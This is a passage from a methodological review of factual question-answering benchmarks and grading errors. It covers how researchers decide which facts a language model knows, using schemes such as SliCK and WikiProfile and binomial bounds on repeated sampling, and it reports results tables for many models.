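| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 73 | Difficulty |

Of the 3,326 questions removed, 2,299 (69%) were cut for repetition or balance, 809 (24%) for publishers' preferences, 145 (4%) for error or ambiguity, and 73 (2%) for being too easy.

The most striking repetition was a group of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, such as Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840). Haas and colleagues suspect that individual annotators wrote many similar questions because of how OpenAI rewarded the work. To find such groups, they converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for pairs with very similar lists. They also looked for questions that shared words, and found eight about the codes of Indian transport offices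 and seven about episodes of *South Park*. Even if all the reference answers are correct, a model with little knowledge of Colombia could fail all 119 questions for the same reason, and a researcher who counted each failure separately would count the same gap in knowledge 119 times.

Haas and colleagues removed every question whose reference pages came from publishers that use a file on their websites to restrict what AI companies may do with their content. They then reduced the share of common types of answer, such as dates (32.8% of the original answers) and names of people (24.1%).

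They looked for errors only after this, by comparing the reference pages with answers from several models that could search the web. For questions with non-numerical answers, they removed those that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected others where they could. For numerical answers, they required every source to be within 5% of the reference answer.

The 145 questions removed in these two steps were 12% of those remaining, about four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. Part of the difference comes from the stricter test, which included answers found by models. Another part comes from earlier steps, when Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions or dropped some for balance. They preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This tended to keep questions with wrong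 listed answers, since even a model that gives the true answer fails them, so 12% is not an estimate of the error rate in the original set.

The acceptable ranges keep the grader from rejecting numbers close to the reference answer. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the original grader rejected 8,333. Haas and colleagues now accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. They require an exact match for small counts up to 50, allow about 1% either way for numbers up to 10,000, and allow about 5% for larger ones. These changes raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, from 56.5% to 58.4% without removing any questions. Removing the 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6%.

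A range of accepted answers determines whether a number is correct, but a study of consistency also needs a separate rule for when two numbers count as the same answer. A model that answers 8,200 in one sample and 8,360 in the next is correct both times but has given two different answers.

### When the sources disagree

Careful annotators can disagree because Wikipedia contradicts itself. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title to 1492, the year of his birth. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such contradictions are in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages that conflict with a given statement and shows them to a person.

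CLAIRE checked 700 random statements from the English Wikipedia of November 1, 2024 for contradictions with the rest of Wikipedia, and flagged 44. People confirmed 23 of these as contradictions, which is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

Semnani and colleagues also published WikiCollide, a set of 955 annotated facts, of which 331 (34.7%) are inconsistent with another part of Wikipedia. Contradictions are rare and annotation is expensive, so the team deliberately searched for likely cases, and the share is therefore not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. They took 10,000 passages from a list of important articles, split them into 89,300 statements, and kept the 1,880 for which a quick search had found a possible conflict. Annotators then dropped statements that did not faithfully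 reflect their source, which left the final 955.

Of these contradictions, 54.7% involve numbers, and 23.0% involve numbers that differ by only one, often in historical dates. This is a problem for datasets that use dates as answers because they are short and easy to grade. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a dataset whose questions are supposed to have unique answers, conflict with something else in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a dataset for verifying claims, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported have such a conflict.

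A model trained on both pages about Châtellerault might answer 1515 in some samples and 1492 in others. A researcher with a single reference answer would interpret this as a weak belief, even though the model was reproducing a disagreement in its training text.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ElephantBench, a test built from disagreements between web pages. It has 1,094 questions, each with two documented answers. A language model compared pages that a standard quality filter had rejected and picked out pairs that gave incompatible values for the same thing. Another model wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. A model then confirmed that the original pages supported both answers, and a second model searched the web for independent evidence for each. Finally, people reviewed the questions and all of the evidence.

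The models answered from memory and were told to give every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed. Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one to 45.3%. On average, models gave both answers to 38.9% of questions where the sources had measured or estimated something differently, but to 18.0% of those where the sources simply reported different things. Models were also more likely to give both answers when more web pages supported the less common one.

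A documented answer is not always correct. ElephantBench accepts both August 26 and August 27, 1910, as Mother Teresa's date of birth, but models that gave both dates typically identified the second as the date of her baptism. It also accepts both 78 and 80 as the number of members of New Zealand's parliament who voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, although Pan and colleagues say the tally was corrected.

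ElephantBench is therefore useful for studying how models handle disagreement, but questions like these do not belong in a set of known facts. Researchers cannot reliably find such questions by asking models. Even Kimi K3 gave only one answer to nearly half of the benchmark's questions, so a researcher who relied on its responses could easily conclude that those questions were settled.

FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions reflecting what people want to know, uses human checks to exclude disputed facts. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that three annotators checked each proposed answer against the web, not just the page that came with it. They had to mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable pages contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if they found evidence on both sides. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact.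 If a small correction could fix a question, another annotator reviewed the new version and could still reject it.

Even this did not catch every problem. In one published example, the question is the boxer Cristian Mijares's record and the answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, with no date given. If he fought again, the reference answer would be wrong.

### Errors in grading

A grading error can also make a correct answer to a good question look like a false belief. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers to SimpleQA and disagreed with the grader on only two. Yet in their check with the third annotator, 15 of the 56 answers that the grader marked wrong were correct. The two results are compatible because the annotator made few real errors. The grader rejected only 1.6% of the annotator's roughly 959 correct answers, but those 15 answers made up over a quarter of the apparent errors.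 The same thing happens when a model knows nearly everything in the set, so that many of its apparent false beliefs are grading errors.

Haas and colleagues looked for unreliable grades by collecting answers from several models and having the original SimpleQA grader judge each answer ten times at temperature 2, a very random setting. They read the answers on which the ten grades differed most. Some were correct but included extra details. For example, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam but added that he served until 1950. Other answers were close to the right number, such as 180 stars per hour instead of 200 for the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon's classification work. Others hedged or stated that the information was not available.

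They rewrote the grader's instructions accordingly, so it now grades only the part of a response that answers the question. If a response lists several possible answers without giving a final one, the grader marks the question as not attempted. This also matters for testing beliefs, because naming three candidates doesn't show that a model favours any of them.

Regrading finds only unstable grades, so a grader that rejected the same correct answer ten times would pass this test. A second grader can help catch such errors. Calderon and colleagues compared graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on WikiProfile and found 98.2% agreement. Most of the disagreements involved partly correct or unclear answers, which they left out of their analysis. But both graders see the same reference answer, so if it is wrong, they will probably agree on the wrong grade.

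Agreement with human annotators can be lower. On ElephantBench, where the grader has to check for two answers, it matched the annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of responses. Its rates of complete answers differed from theirs by only 1.4 percentage points on average, because many of the errors cancelled out. That is accurate enough for ranking models, but a list of known facts needs the right grade on each item.

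Small grading error rates also add up when researchers ask a question repeatedly. Suppose a model gives the correct answer ten times and the grader wrongly rejects 1.8% of correct answers, independently each time. The chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.982<sup>10</sup>, or about 17%. Requiring ten correct grades out of ten would exclude about one in six facts that the model answers correctly every time. Allowing one rejection would reduce this to about 1%. But if the grader always rejects a particular way of writing the answer and the model always writes it that way, all ten grades will be wrong. Cheng and colleagues average three grades for each response and let the grader answer "unknown", which helps with uncertain cases but not with an error that the grader always makes.

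### Selecting and checking items with models

Language models helped select or check the items in all of these datasets, and where they were used to select for difficulty, the resulting sets are biased. SimpleQA's annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. Both teams wanted tests that would remain hard for future models, but this kind of filter also collects questions and answers that contain errors.

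If a model knows 90% of the facts in the set of 1,000 items with 30 wrong reference answers, it fails about 97 of the 970 items whose reference answers are correct. It also fails nearly all of the other 30, because it gives either the true answer or a different wrong one. A researcher who keeps only the failures has about 127 items, and 24% of them have wrong reference answers, compared with 3% of the original set. In WikiProfile's hand checks, which showed the same tendency on a smaller scale, 18% of the facts flagged by the models' failures were of low quality. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by having people check the questions after the difficulty filter, when errors were most concentrated.

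Selection can also put particular models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's failures helped decide which questions stayed in SimpleQA Verified, and it scored 3.5 points lower there than on the original set. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another model used for selection, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose predecessor was also used, lost only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues used openly available models for the filter to avoid directly targeting the commercial models they planned to compare.

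Using models to check items is easier to defend, as long as people make the final decision. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested this on 1,749 items from 14 datasets that ask whether a document supports a statement. Four models gave a verdict on each item. When a verdict differed from the label, three model-based judges assessed the reasoning behind it. People then read the 344 items that all three judges had let through. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the whole set), 159 ambiguous items (9.1%) and 68 cases where the model was wrong. Replacing the labels with the models' verdicts without this human check would have added 68 errors and given 159 ambiguous items a definite answer.

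Cleaning the set changed the ranking of models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, dropped from second to fifth out of nine. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had helped find errors from this ranking, because the corrections might have favoured them. The method cannot find a wrong label when all four models agree with it, and nobody reviewed the items where the models agreed with the dataset.

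### Building a set for known facts

Before any model has answered the questions, researchers should choose facts that have one settled answer, including both famous and obscure ones. They should not favour questions that models fail, because the set is meant to contain known facts. Keeping only questions that leading models pass would also be a mistake, because it would leave mostly easy facts and hide errors that the models share with the dataset. Researchers can later identify which facts each model knows.

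Models are still useful for finding items to review. If several strong models agree on an answer that contradicts the reference, a person should check the item against sources other than the original page. People should also check a random sample of the remaining items to estimate how many errors the models missed. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate among the remaining items is below 1%. Disputed facts can go into a separate set that records each documented answer. Researchers can also start from a set that others have corrected, such as MMLU-Redux, which has been used in trials of repeated questioning.

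It is safer to use different models to write, grade and answer the questions. In ElephantBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, graded the responses and was one of the models tested. Before reporting that a model holds a false belief, researchers should check the reference answer again. For the two models in the example at the start, this would mean looking up 30 facts for one and about 60 for the other.

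## Deciding which facts a given model knows

Researchers can reuse a well-checked question in any study, but they have to test separately whether each model knows the answer. They ask the model the questions and apply a rule to its answers. For example, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues counted a CounterFact fact as known if the model answered its question correctly once. Of 21,835 facts, 13,564 (62%) counted as known for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 16,936 (78%) for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At least 3,372 facts were therefore known for Llama but not for Gemma.

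A stricter rule gives shorter lists. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, required a model to answer both a question and a paraphrase of it correctly with greedy decoding. The eight small models they tested each passed between 22 and 313 of 1,500 questions from PopQA and three similar datasets. Three sizes of Qwen 3.5 passed 97, 241 and 287 questions, but only 78 questions were on all three lists, so at least one larger model failed 19 of the questions that the smallest passed. When each model is tested on its own list, a difference between models may come from the facts rather than the models, so Dutta and colleagues compared the three sizes on the 78 shared questions.

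### SliCK and its four classes

Both of these rules give a yes-or-no answer. The graded approach, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues wanted to test whether training a model on unfamiliar facts damages its answers about familiar ones, so they first had to sort facts into familiar and unfamiliar for one model, Google's PaLM 2-S.

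The facts came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions such as "Where is Paris located?" built from Wikidata triples. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with more than one correct answer. Their version of PaLM 2-S had not been trained to follow instructions, so they started each prompt with four solved examples of the same kind, which is called a 4-shot prompt. For instance, a question about one person's occupation followed four questions and answers about other people's occupations.

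The choice of examples affects the answer, so the team drew ten different sets of examples at random. With each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. This made 170 answers per fact and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. From these they estimated

P<sub>Correct</sub>(*q*, *a*; *M*, *T*) = share of model *M*'s answers to question *q* at temperature *T* that match the reference answer *a*.

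The greedy estimate (*T* = 0) uses 10 answers and the sampled estimate (*T* = 0.5) uses 160. Together they determine the class:

| Class | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% | 67.6% |
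| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% | 1.8% |

For Toledo District in Belize, some greedy answers were Punta Gorda and others were Belmopan, the national capital. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers.

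Nobody can look up what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked the classes against later behaviour. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of facts from all four classes, stopped when it performed best on a separate set of questions, and tested it on facts outside the training data. The last column of the table shows the results, which fall in the expected order. Classification was less reliable with fewer than ten prompts, as the fine-tuned model then answered more of the supposedly Unknown facts correctly. In a preliminary comparison, SliCK also did better than asking the model how likely the reference answer was to be right.

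The lower classes do not cleanly separate known facts from unknown ones. A single correct answer in 160 samples makes a fact WeaklyKnown, and a model can guess one when there are few plausible answers. Only 5% of the questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where someone was born. PaLM 2-S had far fewer possible answers to choose from for countries, though it may well also have learned more about them. Strict grading can place facts in too low a class because it marks some correct answers wrong. Of 100 answers that did not exactly match the reference, Gekhman and colleagues found that six were paraphrases of it and four were correct but more or less specific.

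A label also applies only to the version of the model that produced the answers. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned PaLM 2-S entirely on Unknown facts. At its best point during fine-tuning, the model still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, but this fell to 55.8% once it had memorised all the new facts. A researcher who classifies facts before fine-tuning and assumes the model still knows them afterwards could mistake this damage for a change of belief, or even for lying.

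### Where to draw the line

Later studies also sorted facts into classes but defined the classes differently. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used three classes and ten 4-shot prompts to find out which facts were new to Llama 3.1 8B. A fact is HighlyKnown if every answer is correct, Unknown if none is, and MaybeKnown otherwise. Of 21,036 facts, 2,732 (13%) were HighlyKnown, 3,931 (19%) MaybeKnown and 14,373 (68%) Unknown.

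Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, instead drew 32 samples per question at temperature 0.5. They classed a fact as Highly Known if at least 85% of the answers were correct, Maybe Known from 30% up to 85%, Weakly Known below 30%, and Unknown if no answer was correct.

Suppose a model names Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District in 28 of 32 samples and Belmopan in the other four. The fact is Highly Known under the 85% rule, because 87.5% of the answers are correct. Under a rule that requires every answer to be correct, it is only MaybeKnown, the same class as a fact that the model gets right once in 32 attempts. The original SliCK rule could not classify the fact from these samples, because its top two classes depend on greedy answers under different prompts.

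Unlike a rule requiring perfection, the 85% rule tolerates an occasional grading error, but it treats four unrelated wrong answers the same as four answers of "Belmopan". The repeated answer matters more for a study of belief because it shows which wrong answer is the main alternative to the right one. Researchers can easily distinguish the two cases by recording the wrong answers as well as counting them.

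Zhou and colleagues also have some evidence that their classes predict behaviour outside a quiz. They gave models passages with a changed date. One passage reported that a census counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi in 2006, and the altered versions gave the year as 1966 or 2106. For Highly Known facts, the models soon stopped following the passage as the false date moved further from the true one. For Weakly Known and Unknown facts, they still followed it more than 70% of the time, even when the false date was far from the true one.

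Drawing 32 samples for every fact takes a lot of computation, and a single answer may sometimes be enough. Zhou and colleagues calculated a confidence score from the model's token probabilities for its greedy answer. In all five models they tested, at least 88% of the facts with a score of 0.90 or more were Highly Known. This shortcut requires access to token probabilities and cannot replace a check against the reference answer, because a wrong answer can also have a high score.

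### Facts on which a model is steadily wrong

SliCK puts all the facts that a model never gets right into one class. Yet a model that names a different city each time it is asked for Australia's capital is in a different state from one that always answers Sydney. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, split this class into three. They collected one greedy answer and six samples for each question, and if none was correct, they calculated

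confidence = number of times the most common answer appears / total number of answers.

The table below applies their six classes to the Australian question.

| Class | Greedy answer | Six sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Canberra | All Canberra |
| Maybe known | Canberra | Some or all wrong |
| Weakly known | Sydney | At least one Canberra |
| Unconfident unknown | Sydney | Six other wrong answers, all different |
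| May-confident unknown | Sydney | All wrong, with some repetition |
| Confident unknown | Sydney | All Sydney |

Fang and Tang's overall score gives six points for a highly known fact and one, the lowest score, for a confident unknown, because a confident error is worse than an uncertain one for somebody who wants correct answers. In a study of belief, however, there is as much reason to say that a model believes its answer when it answers Sydney all seven times as when it answers Canberra all seven times.

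Facts that a model consistently gets wrong help researchers distinguish what it believes from what is true. If a model believes that Australia's capital is Sydney, a test of honesty should treat "Canberra" as the suspicious answer. In a dataset of only correctly known facts, belief and truth always coincide, so a probe that detects truth would get the same score as one that detects the model's beliefs. Consistent errors also let researchers compare how easily a model can be persuaded to give up a false answer and a true one.

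Removing these facts would also affect some models more than others. Fang and Tang tested several models on 3,000 questions from HaluEval, a dataset for studying false answers. The more accurate models were more consistent whether or not they were right. They had more facts classed as highly known, more classed as confident unknowns, and fewer in the uncertain classes.

Researchers should examine an error that a model repeats before calling it a false belief. The reference answer may be wrong, or the error may occur only with one prompt. Fang and Tang repeated each question in the same words, so their method cannot rule out the second possibility. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can be certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one. In one Mistral model, these high-certainty errors were more common at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1, so some of the apparent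 certainty came from the setting. SliCK uses answers from several prompts, and applying Fang and Tang's classes to such answers would help identify errors that persist across prompts.

With seven answers, a fact is an unconfident unknown only if all seven differ, which is impossible when there are fewer than seven plausible wrong answers. Two of Fang and Tang's examples of the unknown classes include the correct answer, Jupiter, among the responses to a question about the largest planet, so by their rule those facts should count as known.

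### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the fact, or because the question does not bring the fact out. Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to separate these cases. They drew eight samples for every question at temperature 1 and gave each question *q* a grade:

*g*(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

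Partly correct and unclear responses do not count toward the grade. A model that gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four unclear ones gets a grade of 0.75. A model that declines to answer seven times and is right once would get a perfect grade, although responses that don't count were rare overall.

A fact is *encoded* if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks that include the original passage. A fact is *known* if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four questions without the passage, which are the formal and conversational versions of the direct and reverse questions. Neither rule uses the multiple-choice versions.

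One example is the fact that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form Love and Money. If a model completes the article with his name in five of eight samples, it encodes the fact. If it then names him every time in response to both direct questions, but names the band in only four of eight samples for one of the reverse questions, its grade on that reverse question is exactly 0.5. The model therefore does not count as knowing the fact, even though most of its answers are right.

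Calderon and colleagues tested encoding without letting the model reason in writing first, because reasoning could let it work out an answer it had not stored. They tested knowledge both with and without written reasoning. The results for five of their 13 models are below.

| Model | Not encoded or known | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly | Known with reasoning, not encoded |
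|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The leading models at the time, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, this fell to 11 or 12%. These last figures slightly understate the failure rate with reasoning, because a fact counts as recalled if the model passes either with or without reasoning, and the models failed with reasoning on some facts they had recalled without it.

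The larger Gemma models encoded many more facts but did not recall all of them. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but never recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the article, but 74% when they reversed it. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that models can recognise many answers they cannot produce. Weak distractors, such as Friends Again in the earlier example, may partly explain this result.

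Written reasoning might help a model retrieve a stored fact, or help it infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval because, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded. This doesn't exclude inference, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. However, each question needs only one fact, which makes long chains of inference less likely.

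Calderon and colleagues simply prompted the three larger Gemma models to reason step by step. This made the models more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all eight right. With reasoning, these models would therefore seem to know more facts if one correct answer is enough, and fewer if nearly all eight must be correct.

### What it takes to call a fact unknown

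WikiProfile's results suggest that some facts in SliCK's Unknown class may be stored in the model. The class contains facts that a model did not produce in 170 attempts, but none of SliCK's prompts included the passage from which the model might have learned the fact. Gekhman and colleagues' check does not rule this out. It shows that the model still failed to produce the answers after fine-tuning, which would also happen if it had stored the facts but could not recall them.

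Checking what a model knows matters when a study depends on the model not knowing something. A researcher who tries to teach a model a new fact may only be making one it already knows easier to recall. Pletenev and colleagues wrote new questions to avoid any that models had seen in training, but they took the facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and Llama already knew roughly a third of them to some degree. Invented facts and events that happened after the model's training are safer, although Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because models might treat them differently from real ones.

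In an honesty test, a model that can't recall a fact can appear to be concealing it. Suppose a model completes the article about Love and Money correctly but says it doesn't know when asked to name the bassist. Without further evidence, the researcher can't tell whether the model is withholding the name or can't retrieve it.

A model does not necessarily believe a fact that it encodes. A passage that ends just before the answer helps a great deal, and a model that needs that help to produce a name does not give the same answer across situations. Some completions may also be good guesses, even though the WikiProfile team tried to remove the guessable ones. Conversely, researchers who examine a model's activations sometimes find signs of facts that its answers do not reveal. A description of the test result, such as "not recalled in eight samples without reasoning", is therefore more accurate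 than "unknown".

### Choosing a filter

The table lists the main rules for keeping a fact. The five-sample row is a generic version of the rules some studies use to establish a model's default belief.

| Rule | Source | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 170 | Gekhman and colleagues (any Known class) | Lucky guesses and facts that the model usually gets wrong |
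| One correct answer | Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Guesses and answers that would change with the wording |
| Correct greedy answers to two wordings | Dutta and colleagues | Answers that are only slightly more likely than a wrong one |
| Five correct samples out of five | Generic | Answers that hold for only one prompt |
| One greedy answer and six samples, all correct | Fang and Tang (highly known) | Answers that hold for only one prompt |
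| Most of eight samples correct on each of four questions | Calderon and colleagues (known) | Up to three wrong answers in eight on every question |
| At least 85% of 32 samples correct | Zhou and colleagues (Highly Known) | Up to four wrong answers, even if all four are the same |
| Greedy answers correct under ten prompts | Gekhman and colleagues (HighlyKnown) | Facts on which sampled answers vary |
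| Every answer correct across ten prompts | Pletenev and colleagues (HighlyKnown) | Responses that contain the right answer alongside a wrong one |

The last entry reflects how Pletenev and colleagues graded answers. They accepted any response that contained the reference answer or one of its aliases, so "Canberra or Sydney" would pass.

A careful filter needs both several prompts, to reveal whether answers depend on the prompt, and several samples per prompt, to reveal variation that a single greedy answer would miss. A handful of samples still gives only a rough estimate of an answer rate. With eight samples per question, Calderon and colleagues could estimate the overall share of facts that passed to within about half a percentage point, but facts near the cut-off could easily change class if they ran the test again.

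How strict to be depends on which mistake would do more harm. A study of lying or persuasion should use a strict rule for known facts, because the greater danger is including a fact that the model never really held. In a study that teaches new facts, the greater danger is including one that the model already knows, so the researcher should reject any fact that the model gets right even once, with or without the original passage. Strict rules for known facts also favour famous facts, such as the capital of France, and the findings may not apply to obscure ones, such as the bassist of a Scottish band.

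The filter should also match the experiment. If the model will reason before answering in the main test, it should do so in the filter, and researchers should repeat the filter after any further training. Answering quiz questions correctly is weak evidence of how firmly a model will hold to those answers. In Dutta and colleagues' experiments, models later accepted a user's false answer for 52% to 96% of the facts that had passed the filter. The MASK benchmark instead compares the answers a model gives to related questions.

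## What repeating the same question can show

Most rules for deciding whether a model knows a fact involve asking it the same question several times and counting the answers. But a short run of identical answers is fairly likely even when the model often answers differently, and a long run may reflect a habit instead of knowledge.

### From samples to an answer rate

Suppose a model names Canberra in ten samples out of ten. Its answer rate for Canberra, *p*, may be 1, but a model with a rate of 0.8 would also do this about once in nine attempts. If the samples are independent, the probability that exactly *k* of *n* samples are Canberra follows the binomial distribution:

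P(*k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) · *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>.

When all the samples agree, *k* equals *n* and the expression reduces to *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p*<sub>low</sub> = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If the true rate were below *p*<sub>low</sub>, a run of *n* identical answers would happen less than 5% of the time, so *p*<sub>low</sub> is a one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate.

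| Identical answers | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on *p* | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A model can give the same answer three times in a row even if it usually answers differently. The bound also assumes that the researcher chose which answer to count in advance, for example by using the reference answer. If any repeated answer counts, a short run is even weaker evidence of consistency. A model that is equally likely to answer with any of three cities will give the same one three times in a row in one of every nine runs, on average.

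Many rules for judging consistency allow one exception. If a model answers "Canberra" to a question with probability 0.8, the chance that it gives that answer at least nine times in ten samples is 10 × 0.8<sup>9</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 38%.

| Answer rate | Passes "nine of ten" | Passes "ten of ten" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 35% |
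| 0.95 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99.6% | 90% |

Of 1,000 questions with a rate of 0.8, about 376 would pass the more lenient rule, even though the model answers each of them differently one time in five.

### Why selected facts later look less steady

Choosing facts because all their samples agreed favours those whose samples agreed partly by chance. Suppose that, before any testing, the rate *p* at which the model gives a particular answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (a uniform prior). After the model gives that answer ten times out of ten, the probability density of *p* is 11*p*<sup>10</sup>, which has a mean of 11/12. New samples should therefore give the same answer only about 92% of the time, and the chance that another ten will all do so is 11/21, or about 52%.

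Real answer rates are not uniform, and the effect is smaller when most are close to 1. If 700 questions have a rate of 0.99 and 300 have a rate of 0.8, about 633 of the first group and 32 of the second will pass a ten-of-ten rule. New samples on these 665 questions will agree about 98% of the time.

This matters most when a researcher uses the selection samples as a baseline. Suppose a user's objection appears to reduce agreement from 100% to 92%. Under the uniform prior, the researcher would see the same drop without the objection. To measure the objection's effect, the researcher can draw new samples after the selection, some with the objection and some without, and compare them. The researcher should keep questions that show less agreement in the new samples, since removing them would select for luck again.

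Calderon and colleagues also used the binomial distribution to estimate how often a model would repeat its success on a question. They treated the observed share of correct answers as the true rate. If a model answered a question correctly eight times out of eight, the formula therefore predicts a perfect score in every future run. With a uniform prior on the true rate, the chance that the next eight answers are all correct is 9/17, or 53%.

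### Guessing afresh and guessing by habit

Repeating a question reliably exposes a model that guesses at random each time. On an item with four options, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million. Even if only nine of the ten answers had to be correct, the model would pass only about three items in 100,000.

On multiple-choice items like WikiProfile's, repeating a question cannot detect a fixed but arbitrary preference, such as always choosing the third or longest option when the model does not know the answer. If a model knows 600 of 1,000 four-option items and has such a preference on the other 400, it will be right on a quarter of those and answer 700 correctly every time. It will then appear to know 100 facts that it got right by luck, and more samples will not reveal the mistake.

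The number of steady errors gives a rough estimate of how many items the model gets right by luck. With four options, an arbitrary preference is wrong three times as often as it is right, so there should be about a third as many lucky items as steady errors. This estimate is too high if the model learned some of its errors from misleading text, because those errors have no lucky counterparts. Shuffling the options is a more direct check.

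### Ten repetitions of two exams

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same answer when a question is repeated. They used MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per item, and the 1,273 five-option items in the test set of MedQA, which come from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The prompt asked for the letter of the answer before any explanation, and in most runs the researchers limited the model to three tokens, so it could not write out its reasoning first.

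A question is SURE if the model chose the same option at least nine times, and UNSURE otherwise. The labels don't measure correctness. Some results for MMLU-Redux are below.

| Model | Temperature | SURE | SURE and right | SURE and wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 43% | 10% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 10% | 1% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 58% | 22% | 64.5% |
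| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 41% | 33% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 24% | 10% | 46.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.3 | 99% | 70% | 29% | 70.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.0 | 98% | 69% | 29% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80% | 18% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 78% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 15% | 82.6% |
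| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 87% | 77% | 10% | 82.3% |

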